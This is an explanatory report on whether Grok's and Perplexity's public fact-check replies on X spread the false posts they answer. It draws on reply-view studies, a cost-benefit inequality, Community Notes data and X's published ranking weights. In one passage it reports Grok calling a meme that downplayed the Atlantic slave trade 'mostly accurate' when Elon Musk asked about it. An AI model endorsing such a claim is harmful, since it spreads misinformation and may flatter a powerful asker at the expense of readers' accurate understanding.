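# AI fact-check replies on social media and whether they spread the claims they correct

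## What an automated fact-check reply is, and how it could spread the claim it corrects

An automated fact-check reply is a public answer that an AI account posts on a social network when a user asks it whether someone else's post is true. This happens mainly on X, formerly Twitter, where the best-known such account is Grok, a chatbot from one of Elon Musk's companies. X also has Community Notes, short corrections or pieces of context that contributors write and rate, and that appear beneath a post if they pass the rating. AI systems write some of these notes too.

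Automated fact-check replies are appealing because they are fast. A false claim can circulate for hours before a professional fact-checker looks at it, while Grok usually answers within minutes. The worry is that a public correction also adds activity around the false post, and social networks tend to show people more of whatever draws activity. Asking "is this true?" might put the post in front of people who would otherwise never have seen it. If they don't read the answer, the correction could leave more people believing the claim than if nobody had responded to the post.

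### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an account posts a photograph of a flooded street and says that a dam burst there this morning. The photograph is three years old, and no dam has burst. Another user replies to this original post with "@grok is this true?" This request is also a public post, and it appears beneath the original post in the thread. Shortly afterwards, Grok's account answers the request, saying that the picture comes from an older flood and that no news outlet reports a burst dam. This AI reply is two steps below the original post, so someone who sees the original post in a feed has to open the thread to find the reply.

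Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 pairs of user messages and Grok answers from March to May 2025. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond, but users who wanted a claim verified tagged it a median of about six hours after the original post went up. Much of the post's audience may have already seen it and moved on by then.

Users phrase requests loosely ("is this accurate?", "is this real?"), and the answers are often shorter than 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM looked at early answers for Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?* and found that many cited professional fact-checkers, including BOOM, as evidence. So some of these replies repeat a human fact-checker's verdict in a place where the fact-checker never posted it.

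Real threads are more complicated than the flood example. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues gathered 41,735 interactions between August and November 2025 and found that requests for fact-checks were more common deep in conversations than at the top. The claim being checked is often a comment on someone else's post, and its audience is usually smaller than the post's. AI replies can also disappear. When Mei and colleagues checked again after 48 hours, about 15 percent of the replies could no longer be retrieved, and in most of the deleted cases they checked by hand, the user's message was gone too. A user who deletes an embarrassing question may also remove the correction, while the original post stays up.

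### Who runs the accounts, and who may ask

Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, got there first. It launched its AskPerplexity account on 25 February 2025, and Musk announced the same service for Grok on 7 March, as KOCPC (2025), a Taiwanese technology site, reported. One of the first requests to Grok asked whether it was true that you could now tag Grok. (It was.)

xAI, which makes Grok, merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). X is part of the same corporate group, so the account that answers the request and the feed that determines how far the original post travels have the same owner.

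Access to Grok has tightened over time. From August 2025, users who didn't pay faced stricter caps than subscribers, though xAI never published the numbers. Over the following three months, Grok answered only about 62 percent of the posts that tagged it, by Mei and colleagues' count. On 12 March 2026, free users who tagged Grok began to receive a notice that the feature was for Premium and Premium+ subscribers only, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). They could still use Grok privately in its own tab. The plan table in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), from October, lists "daily access to Grok" for free accounts but doesn't mention tagging it in threads.

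Nearly all the research uses data from 2025, before the March 2026 paywall. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, only 11 to 13 percent of the people who tagged Grok had verified accounts, and verification on X now comes mostly with a paid plan. The paywall would have excluded most of those people. There are probably fewer requests now, from a narrower set of people, so the 2025 averages may not hold.

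People still ask Grok to check claims. In November 2026, Musk tagged it to ask whether the claims in a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade were true, and Grok replied that they were "mostly accurate" (Landymore, 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*). Another user then tagged Grok to ask whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, and Grok answered yes and quoted the account's posts. An AI reply can endorse the original post as well as correct it, and the person asking may have far more followers than the person who made the claim.

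Automated corrections on this network are older than chatbots. In 2018 the Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos launched Fátima, a bot that scanned Twitter for links to stories its journalists had already debunked and replied to the people who shared them. Poynter (2018) reported about 15 replies a day. According to IJNet, the bot favoured accounts with many followers and chose from a set of stock replies. The Brazilian Report (2021) wrote that Twitter blocked its access in 2021. Unlike Fátima, which replied unprompted with verdicts people had written, Grok replies when a user asks and writes the verdict itself.

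### Three places to put a correction

An automated fact-check can be an AI reply in the thread, which anyone can read but most viewers of the original post have no particular reason to come across. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok answer had 44 views, which they attributed largely to its position inside an existing thread.

A Community Note works differently, because X attaches it to the original post. A contributor drafts the note, others rate it, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. After that, everyone who sees the post also sees the note. Since September 2025, some drafts have come from AI note writers, automated accounts that X allows to submit notes for humans to rate, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. But notes are slow and rare. In Bobek and colleagues' data, fewer than one in twenty of the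 posts that users asked Grok about received a note, and contributors rated only 18.8 percent of the written notes helpful. Displayed notes appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, and in 86 percent of those cases someone had already asked Grok about it.

The third place is the asker's own screen. X puts a button at the top right of each post that opens a private chat in which Grok explains the post, and free users could still use Grok in its own tab after the paywall began. A private answer adds no post to the thread for other people to react to, but it also doesn't help anyone else who sees the flood photograph.

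Where a correction appears affects whether extra attention to a post spreads its claim. If the post displays a note, extra views of the post are also views of the correction. If the correction is an AI reply three screens down, the extra views are mostly of the claim alone. A private answer creates no public conversation that could bring the post more views. Someone who objects to AI fact-checks in threads because they spread false claims may therefore have no objection to displayed notes or private answers.

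### Four different ways a correction could make things worse

People who say that correcting a falsehood "only makes it worse" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often used as evidence for another.

Amplification means views of the original post that would not have occurred without the correction, whether or not the viewers believe the claim. If the correction led a thousand more people to see the flood photograph, but they all recognised the street from an old news story and didn't believe the post, that would still be amplification.

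First exposure happens when the correction introduces the claim to someone who had never heard it. Amplification can cause this, but so can the correction alone. A reader who comes across Grok's answer in a feed learns of a rumour about a dam without seeing the original post. This is a concern because of the familiarity effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has met it before. A month later, the reader might remember something about a dam but forget the rest, including the correction.

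Belief backfire is the claim that a correction leaves its readers more convinced of the falsehood than they would have been without it. This could happen without the original post reaching anyone new. For example, ten people who already believe the dam burst might read Grok's answer and all decide that Grok is covering something up.

The person who posted the photograph may also react to being publicly corrected by a machine, either by posting more false stories or by becoming nastier. Their behaviour could change in this way even if they privately accept that the photograph was old.

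All four could be true, or only one. Testing them requires different kinds of evidence. Researchers can't detect backfire from view counts, nor can they measure amplification in a survey experiment where every participant reads the correction, because the experimenter has decided who sees what.

### The worry as four premises

The argument that AI replies spread the claims they correct is mainly about amplification, and it involves engagement and X's For You feed. Engagement is the set of actions X records on a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, quotes and clicks. The For You feed is the default feed on X. A ranking model selects and orders its posts, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

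1. The request and the AI reply count as engagement with the original post, or provoke more of it.
2. X's ranking turns that engagement into more views of the original post.
3. Many of the added viewers never see the AI reply.
4. The false belief that the added views create exceeds the false belief that the AI reply removes.

Part of premise 1 is true almost by definition, because a request is a reply to the original post and X counts replies. It is less clear whether requests and answers provoke further engagement. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, argues that they do. People can like and repost Grok's answers and see them in their feeds, like any other content on X, and Kirschenbaum says the answers draw attention both from users who agree and from users who jeer. That seems right for the famous cases, but the median Grok answer in Bobek and colleagues' data received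 no likes, reposts or replies.

The right baseline for measuring the effect of AI replies is a world without the AI account, where users would still argue about posts. Without Grok, the user who doubted the flood photograph might have replied "fake" or "source?", and X would have counted one reply either way. In that case the AI has added only its own answer and whatever follows from it. But tagging Grok takes so little effort that it probably draws in some people who would otherwise have scrolled on. Indicator cites an estimate by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand of almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity in about half a year, and it is hard to believe that all of those users would otherwise have posted their doubts themselves.

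Premise 2 depends on how X's ranking model weighs replies, and on whether it treats a request for a fact-check like any other reply. A platform could in principle treat such a request as a warning sign about the post. Apart from ranking, a post may also gain views when someone sees the request or the AI reply first and then goes up the thread to find out what it refers to. When Musk asked Grok about the slave-trade meme, anyone who saw his question could open the meme with one tap.

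A person who takes the second route, through the AI reply, has already seen the correction. Premise 3 therefore applies mostly to people who see the original post when the ranking model puts it in their feed on its own. For them the premise is plausible, given where AI replies appear.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three premises alone. They imply only that some people see the claim because of the correction but miss the correction itself. Whether this is worse than leaving the post alone depends on how many such people there are and how much they end up believing the claim, compared with how much the reply helps the people who read it. Premise 4 is about the size of these effects, so it needs numerical evidence.

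### The test in symbols

The reply does net harm when

V × b > R × c

where

- V is the number of extra views of the original post, meaning views that would not have occurred without the request and the AI reply;
- b is the average amount of false belief that one of those extra views adds;
- R is the number of views of the AI reply;
- c is the average amount of false belief that one view of the AI reply removes.

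The left side is the total false belief the correction creates by spreading the post, and the right side is the total it removes. Both b and c must be on the same scale. A convenient one is the chance that a person believes the claim, so b = 0.02 means that every hundred extra views produce two more believers. If several people tag Grok under the same post, R is the total number of views of all the answers, and V is the total number of extra views those answers caused.

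This example uses R = 44, the median that Bobek and colleagues found, and made-up values for b and c. Suppose that reading the reply lowers a person's chance of believing the claim by 20 percentage points (c = 0.2), and that an extra view of the original post raises it by 2 points (b = 0.02). The reply then removes 44 × 0.2 = 8.8 believers, so the break-even point is V = 8.8 / 0.02 = 440 extra views. That is an increase of less than half a percent for a post that already has 100,000 views, but it would more than double the audience of a post with 300.

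The worry is plausible because, when few people read the reply, a very small increase in a popular post's views is enough to cancel the benefit. Different assumptions can easily reverse this result. If b is 0.002, the break-even point moves to 4,400 extra views. If b keeps its first value but 200,000 people read the reply, the original post would need 2 million extra views to cancel the benefit. Each of the four quantities has to be measured, because nobody can settle the question by judging which case sounds more typical.

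R can be read from the view counts that X reports for each post. V is harder to measure because no one can observe what would have happened to the same post if nobody had asked for a fact-check. To estimate it, researchers need to either randomly assign which posts get a correction or carefully compare corrected posts with similar uncorrected ones. For b and c, they can run experiments that show some people the claim, others the claim with a correction, and others neither. If participants pay attention to everything, though, the results may overstate the effect of a half-second glance in a feed.

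Both averages also depend on who sees the post and the reply. People who open a thread to find out whether the dam really burst probably doubt it already, so a reply can reduce their belief less, which lowers c. Many of the people who see the original post in a feed will scroll past it or won't believe it, which also lowers b.

A few posts and replies get most of the views, so multiplying a median by an average gives a poor estimate of the total across many posts. AI replies could do a little good in nearly every thread and still do harm overall if the harm is concentrated in a few very large threads, and the reverse is equally possible.

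These quantities can be negative. If a correction makes people less willing to repost the original post, V can be negative, and the correction then shrinks the false post's audience. If the correction strengthens belief in the false claim, an effect called belief backfire, c is negative and the AI reply does harm even without amplification. First exposure affects both b and c. People who had no opinion about the dam have the most room to acquire a false one, which raises b, and c falls if some readers first hear of the dam from the reply itself.

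The test also shows how much the argument depends on premise 3. If every extra viewer read the AI reply, R would be at least as large as V. Then, provided the reply removes some belief, there would be net harm only if b were larger than c, meaning that seeing the claim adds more belief than reading the correction removes.

The inequality doesn't account for how the corrected person behaves afterwards. If the person who posted the flood photograph responds to Grok's correction by posting five more false stories, the views of those stories are also a harm of the correction, but V counts only views of the original post.

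## How many people see the AI's reply

Two research teams have recorded R, the number of views of the AI reply, for roughly 200,000 of Grok's answers. Most reached almost nobody, but a few reached a large audience.

### How often people ask, and who asks

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) set out to collect every English-language fact-check request that users made to Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Their total was almost 1.4 million in the version that Indicator covered in January 2026 and 1,671,841 in the February version. It is 1,555,275, or about 7,000 a day, in the September 2026 revision, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*. In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

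Other researchers found a larger share. Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8 percent of the messages to Grok as attempts to verify something, and Mei and colleagues put fact-checking at 21.7 percent. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Mei and colleagues let one exchange fall into several categories, such as both fact-checking and a general search for information. If the looser definitions better match what users intended, 1.6 million is an undercount.

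People were still asking at a similar rate in early 2026. In January and February, Wack and Warren took a 10 percent sample of the replies that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of users ask every day. Wack and Warren also say that X now reserves Grok's answers for Premium subscribers when demand is high, which is a narrower paywall than the reports from March suggested.

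Some requests to Grok don't express doubt. Wack and Warren had a language model sort the requests, and it labelled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some people tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it called about half of the posts true, so those replies weren't corrections.

Rand found that Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16 percent more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request.

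Most of the people asking have small audiences. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half had 184 followers or fewer, and about 20 percent had verified accounts. More than three quarters had posted at least a thousand times, so most weren't newcomers. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8 percent of users tagged Grok only once, but they had only a sample of Grok's answers, so they would have missed many repeat requests.

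### Where the answer ends up

Bobek and colleagues searched X for Grok's posts minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They traced each answer to the message that prompted it, and then to the post the message was about. This produced their 169,137 message-answer pairs and 69,157 distinct posts that people had asked about.

In 79.8 percent of the pairs, the user tagged Grok in a reply within an existing thread. The user's message came a median of 5.18 hours after the thread started. Grok's median response time, then under three minutes, had fallen to 59 seconds by early 2026, according to Wack and Warren. The median answer received 44 views, and Bobek and colleagues infer from this that the person who asked is usually the main reader.

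Mei and colleagues found even smaller audiences in the autumn of 2025. When they checked each answer 48 hours after first collecting it, half had 20 views or fewer. Three quarters had no likes, and 95 percent had no reposts. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views.

Mei and colleagues offer several reasons for this difference. The people who tagged Grok had far fewer followers than the people who started the threads. They tagged it a median of 7.8 hours after the first post, when the thread had probably already received most of its attention. They also tagged it slightly more often at times of day when fewer Americans were active. In about half of the exchanges, they tagged Grok in a reply to another reply rather than in a direct reply to the top post.

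The two medians, 44 and 20, aren't strictly comparable. Bobek and colleagues covered messages in all languages from Grok's first months on X, while Mei and colleagues sampled English-language exchanges and used a fixed 48-hour wait. Both medians also cover every use of Grok, including jokes and requests for pictures. Fact-checks may reach fewer people than the average reply, because users tend to request them deeper in the thread and much later than they start casual chats. In Bobek and colleagues' data, casual chats started a median of about seven minutes after the original post. So R = 44 is probably too high for a typical fact-check.

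A view records only that the answer appeared on a screen, not that anyone read it, and one person can account for several views. If the asker opens the answer twice, that might count as two of the 44 views.

Also, in Mei and colleagues' data, more than a third of the posts that tagged Grok got no reply from it. In those cases R is zero, so any extra views the request may bring to the original post come without a correction from Grok.

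### Whether requests bring Community Notes

An AI reply that few people see could still help indirectly. If many requests under a false post alerted Community Notes writers, they might write a note that ends up displayed on the post.

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the first formal request for a note came a median of 7.53 hours after the post, and the first written note after 10 hours. Users who asked Grok to verify a post typically did so about 15 hours before a note appeared on it.

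Bobek and colleagues therefore tested whether posts with more Grok requests were more likely to get a note, using a regression that controlled for the post's likes, replies, reposts and topic, and for the size and age of the account. The number of requests did not predict a displayed note (coefficient −0.006, p = 0.67). The kind of request did, with posts that someone had asked Grok to verify having 3.7 times the odds of a displayed note. Posts with many replies were also more likely to have one. This looks like two groups of people independently noticing the same dubious posts.

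However, the null result is weaker evidence than it seems. Bobek and colleagues collected about 452,000 of Grok's posts over almost three months, whereas Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last week of August 2025 alone. Even allowing for growth in Grok's use over the summer, the sample probably contains only a small fraction of the requests under each post. This makes the count of requests noisy and a real relationship harder to detect. Requests are also replies, so controlling for replies may remove part of the effect the regression was meant to measure.

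More recent data also show that notes seldom appear. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts, excluding replies, that users had questioned in early 2026. Months later, 968 of them (3.3 percent) had a displayed note. Only 55 of those notes were on display before the first request in the sample, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after it. Wack and Warren also recovered 30,390 answers from Grok about the same set of posts, or about thirty for every post with a displayed note. Most of the false posts that people ask about get a correction from the AI but no note.

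### Why one dataset shows 38.8 likes per answer

A third dataset seems to contradict these findings. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts in total. Grok's posts received an average of 38.8 likes, far above the median of zero in both of the other studies.

Part of the explanation is the difference between a mean and a median. If 999 answers get no likes and one gets 38,800, the mean is 38.8 and the median is zero. Likes on X are spread very unequally, so a few famous answers can raise the mean for the whole group.

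But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mei and colleagues also calculated a mean, of 0.78 likes, about a fiftieth as many. The samples must also differ. Mei and colleagues drew answers hour by hour, in proportion to how often people were using Grok. Migliarini and colleagues gathered whole threads through a commercial data service and dropped any with fewer than two posts, and some of their threads had thousands. This collection could easily contain too many popular conversations, but the paper doesn't describe how the service selected threads in enough detail to be sure. The 48-hour limit in Mei and colleagues' study probably explains less, since most posts on X get most of their attention early.

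The average of 38.8 likes is therefore a poor guide for estimating R. The dataset is more useful for comparing Grok with people in the same conversation. Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's posts with users' posts, leaving out the post at the top of each thread, which usually attracts far more attention than the rest. Users averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies per post, while Grok averaged 38.8 and 2.55. In a statistical model that compares posts within the same thread, the gap in likes shrank to 8.3 percent, and the gap in replies was 37.5 percent.

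The shortfall in replies suggests that a typical AI reply prompts less conversation than a typical human comment, which is relevant to the first premise of the worry. The comparison isn't perfect, since a fact-check through Grok adds both a request and an answer to the thread.

Quote posts, which show a post outside its thread to the quoting user's own followers, are a possible exception. Grok's posts were quoted 0.68 times on average and users' posts 0.55 times, although the margins of error overlap slightly. People may be quoting Grok to show their followers a reply that supports their own view, or one they find ridiculous.

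### The test with measured audiences

With R = 44, the reply removes 44 × c of false belief. If b equals c, meaning that one view of the claim adds as much false belief as one view of the reply removes, 44 extra views of the original post cancel the reply's effect. The threads that Mei and colleagues sampled began with posts that had a median of 39,304 views, and 44 extra views would increase that by about 0.1 percent. With their median of 20 views per reply, the increase would be 0.05 percent. No researcher could detect a change that small in a single post, and a slight boost from the ranking model would be enough to produce it.

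Setting b equal to c is an unfavorable assumption for the AI reply, because someone who scrolls past a false claim may barely take it in, while someone reading Grok's answer has often looked for it. The example in the previous section made c ten times as large as b, which raised the break-even point to 440 extra views. That is still only about 1.1 percent of the views on a post with 39,304 views.

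Suppose that 100,000 people see one AI reply, perhaps because a well-known account requested it or many users quoted it. If b equals c, the original post needs 100,000 extra views to cancel the benefit. If c is ten times b, it needs a million. For a post that already has 5 million views, these are increases of 2 percent and 20 percent. One reply seen by this many people does as much good as about 2,300 median replies if its readers are equally open to changing their minds. They may not be, since many could be seeing the claim for the first time in Grok's answer.

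Widely seen replies are rare, but they have a large effect on the total. If 999 AI replies got 44 views each and one got 100,000, the thousand replies would have 143,956 views in total, or about 144 each. That is close to the average of 147 that Mei and colleagues measured, even though half of the answers in their sample had 20 views or fewer.

Suppose also that each exchange brings the original post 100 extra views, and that b equals c. In 999 of the 1,000 threads, the reply does net harm, because it gets only 44 views. But the replies do more good than harm overall, because they get 143,956 views in total, while the original posts gain only 100,000. If each exchange brought the original post 200 extra views, the replies would do more harm than good overall.

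The threads are unlikely to all gain the same number of views, however, because whatever makes an AI reply popular probably sends people to the original post as well. If the post in the one big thread gained 300,000 views instead of 100, the total would be 399,900 extra views, and the replies would do net harm again. To work out the total, researchers would need to know how many extra views posts gain in the largest threads.

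### Posts that attract many requests

A false post can also prompt many people to ask Grok the same question. In March 2026, Indicator launched a public tracker of the posts that attract the most English-language fact-checking requests. According to Mantzarlis, it lists the number of fact-checks for each post, a representative answer from Grok, and any Community Notes that contributors have proposed or X has attached.

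Adding up the views of all the answers overstates the good they do. If 500 people ask about one post and each answer gets 44 views, R is 22,000. But many of those views may come from the same people scrolling down the thread, and the tenth answer saying that no dam has burst probably persuades fewer people than the first. The average value of c therefore falls as the number of answers grows. X can also count all 500 requests as replies, so the activity around the post keeps growing.

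Cause and effect are also hardest to separate in these threads. Mantzarlis treats a large number of requests as a sign that a post may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. But people ask about posts they have seen, so a post with millions of views will attract more questions than one with a few hundred. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the posts people asked about averaged more than a million views, far more than an ordinary post gets.

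News events also make it harder to tell whether requests to Grok bring a post more views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts showing how people used Grok in the first days of that conflict. In a week like that, the war increases both views and requests, so a chart of requests against views would slope upward even if the requests brought no extra views.

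## What a reply does to the ranking of the post above it

Nobody appears to have measured V, the extra views that an original post gains because someone requests a fact-check and an AI replies. The second premise of the worry, that X's ranking turns this activity into more views, is therefore only an inference. The best evidence for it is X's published ranking code. There is also a study of how users' replies relate to what X shows them, and an admission by a former X executive.

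### How X scores a post

X builds the For You feed in stages when someone opens it, according to the notes on its public code (X, 2026). One system collects recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another searches the rest of X for posts similar to those the person has engaged with before. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen, or from blocked accounts. A ranking model called Phoenix, built on the same design as Grok, then scores the remaining posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 version of the code, a few thousand posts enter this process, 50 remain after scoring, and the viewer gets 35.

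Phoenix doesn't produce a single estimate of how relevant a post is. For one viewer and one post, it predicts the probability that this viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. A post that seems likely to annoy a viewer therefore ranks lower in that viewer's feed.

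Twitter first published its recommendation algorithm's weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year that no major platform had published such a formula before. He warned that platforms change these weights often, and noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

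X published a new set of weights on 13 August 2026. TechCrunch's report, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, confirms that the release included the weights but doesn't list them. The numbers come from people who have read the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach*, by the web agency Foreground Digital (2026), both give a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5. Foreground Digital also lists a repost at 1, a quote at 5 and "not interested" at −43.2, but its table doesn't include the weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

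X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 if the viewer and the post's author follow each other and the post is neither a reply nor a repost. X also multiplies the post's whole score by 0.75 if it comes from someone the viewer doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from someone they do follow.

Suppose that a viewer has a 3 percent chance of liking the flood photograph and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it, and ignore every other action. Under the 2023 weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.042. If the chance of a reply rises to 1 percent, perhaps because this viewer is the kind of person who challenges dubious photographs, the score becomes 0.150. The August 2026 weights give lower scores unless the viewer and the author follow each other:

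| Weights and author of the post | Score if P(reply) = 0.002 | Score if P(reply) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.042 | 0.150 |
| August 2026, account the viewer follows | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| August 2026, stranger | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| August 2026, viewer and author follow each other | 0.055 | 0.215 |

The probabilities in this example are invented, and leaving out negative actions overstates the post's score. Someone inclined to argue with a post may also be inclined to tell X to stop showing similar posts. If the predicted chance of the viewer choosing "not interested" rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the score falls by 0.043. For a post from an account the viewer follows, that is more than the 0.040 gained from the higher chance of a reply.

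A higher score also doesn't translate into a known number of views. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that their reach could have grown by less or more than that. The effect depends on whether the score beats those of the other posts competing for the same feed. If the last post to make it into a feed scores 0.05, raising the flood photograph's score from 0.025 to 0.065 puts it in the feed, but if the last post scores 0.1, the viewer doesn't see the photograph at either score.

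### One more reply doesn't add five points

Many popular explanations treat the weights as points that a post earns each time someone interacts with it. The Keyword's *x algorithm engagement weights*, which relies on another writer's analysis, attributes weights of 13.5 and 75 to the Phoenix code, although they match the 2023 list. It describes the 75 as an event that "fires" when an author answers a commenter. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like". After the August release, people also divided the weight of a report, −234, by the weight of a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

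The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is wrong because the weights multiply predictions about what the next viewer will do. The formula has no term for how many people have already liked, reported or replied to the post. The weights reflect how often people perform an action as well as how much X values it, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* both describe. People rarely copy links, so the predicted probability of a copy is tiny and needs a large weight to have much effect on the score.

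When a user writes "@grok is this true?" under the flood photograph, the request doesn't directly add 5, or any other amount, to the photograph's score, and neither do five hundred such requests. Any effect has to come through a change in the predictions or through some part of X other than this formula.

Under the formula, a false post can also have both a large audience and many requests to Grok without the requests having caused the views, though this looks like amplification. Phoenix can predict that people will want to challenge a post before anyone has done so. A provocative false post may therefore get a high score and a large audience, and then hundreds of requests to Grok. It would have had those views even if nobody had challenged it, so they don't count towards V.

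### Requests in the feeds of the asker's followers

A request can bring new views to the original post, and the clearest route in the published code is through the asker's followers. X's system for posts from followed accounts stores replies as well as other posts, so a request posted as a reply can become a candidate for a follower's feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X drops the reply if the post above it fails to load, because the reply would lack context. This implies that the follower sees the request together with the post it questions.

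Several rules limit this route. X applies the 0.75 multiplier to the request. It also keeps only the highest-scoring post from each thread, so if the flood photograph is already a candidate for the follower's feed and scores higher than the request, X drops the request. Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code with the help of the chatbot Claude, says in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that strangers don't see replies in the For You feed at all.

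If a tenth of the median asker's 184 followers saw the request in their feeds, the original post would gain 18 views, about as many as the median AI reply got in Mei and colleagues' study. These viewers would see that someone doubted the claim, but would have to open the thread to read the verdict. If the asker had a million followers, even 1 percent of them seeing the request would add 10,000 views.

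Followers of Grok's account could get the AI reply in their feeds by the same route, and would see the correction too. A user who tags Grok in a quote post, rather than a reply, shows the original post to their followers more directly.

### What replying does to the asker's own feed

The code also leaves little doubt that asking for a fact-check can change what the asker sees later. Phoenix's main input is the viewer's engagement history, including replies, and X uses that history both to find posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and to rank everything it finds. A reply asking whether the dam burst becomes part of that history as engagement with that kind of post.

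This might bring other posts by the same account, or other dubious disaster pictures, into the asker's feed. It won't bring back the flood photograph, because X filters out posts a person has already seen. V doesn't count views of these other posts, but they could still create false belief in someone who tried to check a claim.

The main evidence that this happens comes from *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The researchers then labelled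 the values that the posts expressed and compared them with each person's answers.

Posts from followed accounts broadly matched people's stated values, but Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against them. Replies seem to account for part of the mismatch. They made up only 6.8 percent of participants' interactions, but people often replied to posts whose values they didn't share, and replies seemed to influence X's algorithm more than more common actions did. Epstein told 404 Media that there "does seem to be some evidence" for this (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The pattern was stronger among Democrats. The researchers don't know why, but X may simply have more right-wing content for Democrats to object to.

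A request to Grok under a dubious post resembles these replies, since the asker is often challenging something. But the replies in this study predate March 2025, when users could first tag Grok for a public answer, so none of them were fact-check requests to Grok. People who ask a neutral question may differ from people who start an argument, and Phoenix might learn to distinguish them. The study was also observational. Someone who becomes absorbed in an election may argue more, but be shown more political posts for another reason, such as spending longer reading them.

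Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the finding but disputed that it still held. On 18 August 2026, Bier wrote that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). Bier said the prediction of replies was the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that aim to provoke anger. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the study alone, because X can run experiments on its own feed, which outsiders can't, and had little reason to invent the admission.

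Bier said that X fixed the problem in July by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Moon (2026) described a tweak in mid-July as a boost for people's replies in their friends' comment sections. The August code shows a smaller change than Bier's phrase suggests. X adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, which quadruples the weight and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

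In the worked example, with a 1 percent chance of a reply, a friend's post scores 0.065 without the bonus and 0.215 with it. The same post from a stranger scores 0.049 either way. The bonus raises the friend's score from about a third more than the stranger's to more than four times as much. Strangers' posts still benefit from being likely to provoke replies, but they now face much stronger competition. This should reduce the reach of a viral falsehood from an unknown account. But if a friend posts the flood photograph and you are likely to question it, the bonus makes you more likely to see it.

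X hasn't published data to support the claimed tenfold reduction, and Engadget's reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise. One person's feed is poor evidence about everyone else's, so the claim could still be true on average.

### Whether replies change the predictions for other people

A request could bring the original post a large new audience only if it raised the scores that Phoenix gives the post for people with no connection to the asker. There is much less evidence on whether it does.

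Replies would affect a post's ranking most quickly if Phoenix took account of how many the post already has. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* (codepointer, 2026), a walk-through of the January version of the code, describes something like this. According to the walk-through, Phoenix receives up-to-date engagement figures for each post, so its predictions for a post with 500 likes may differ from those it made two hours earlier, when the post had 100. If this is right, a burst of requests could start to raise a post's score within minutes.

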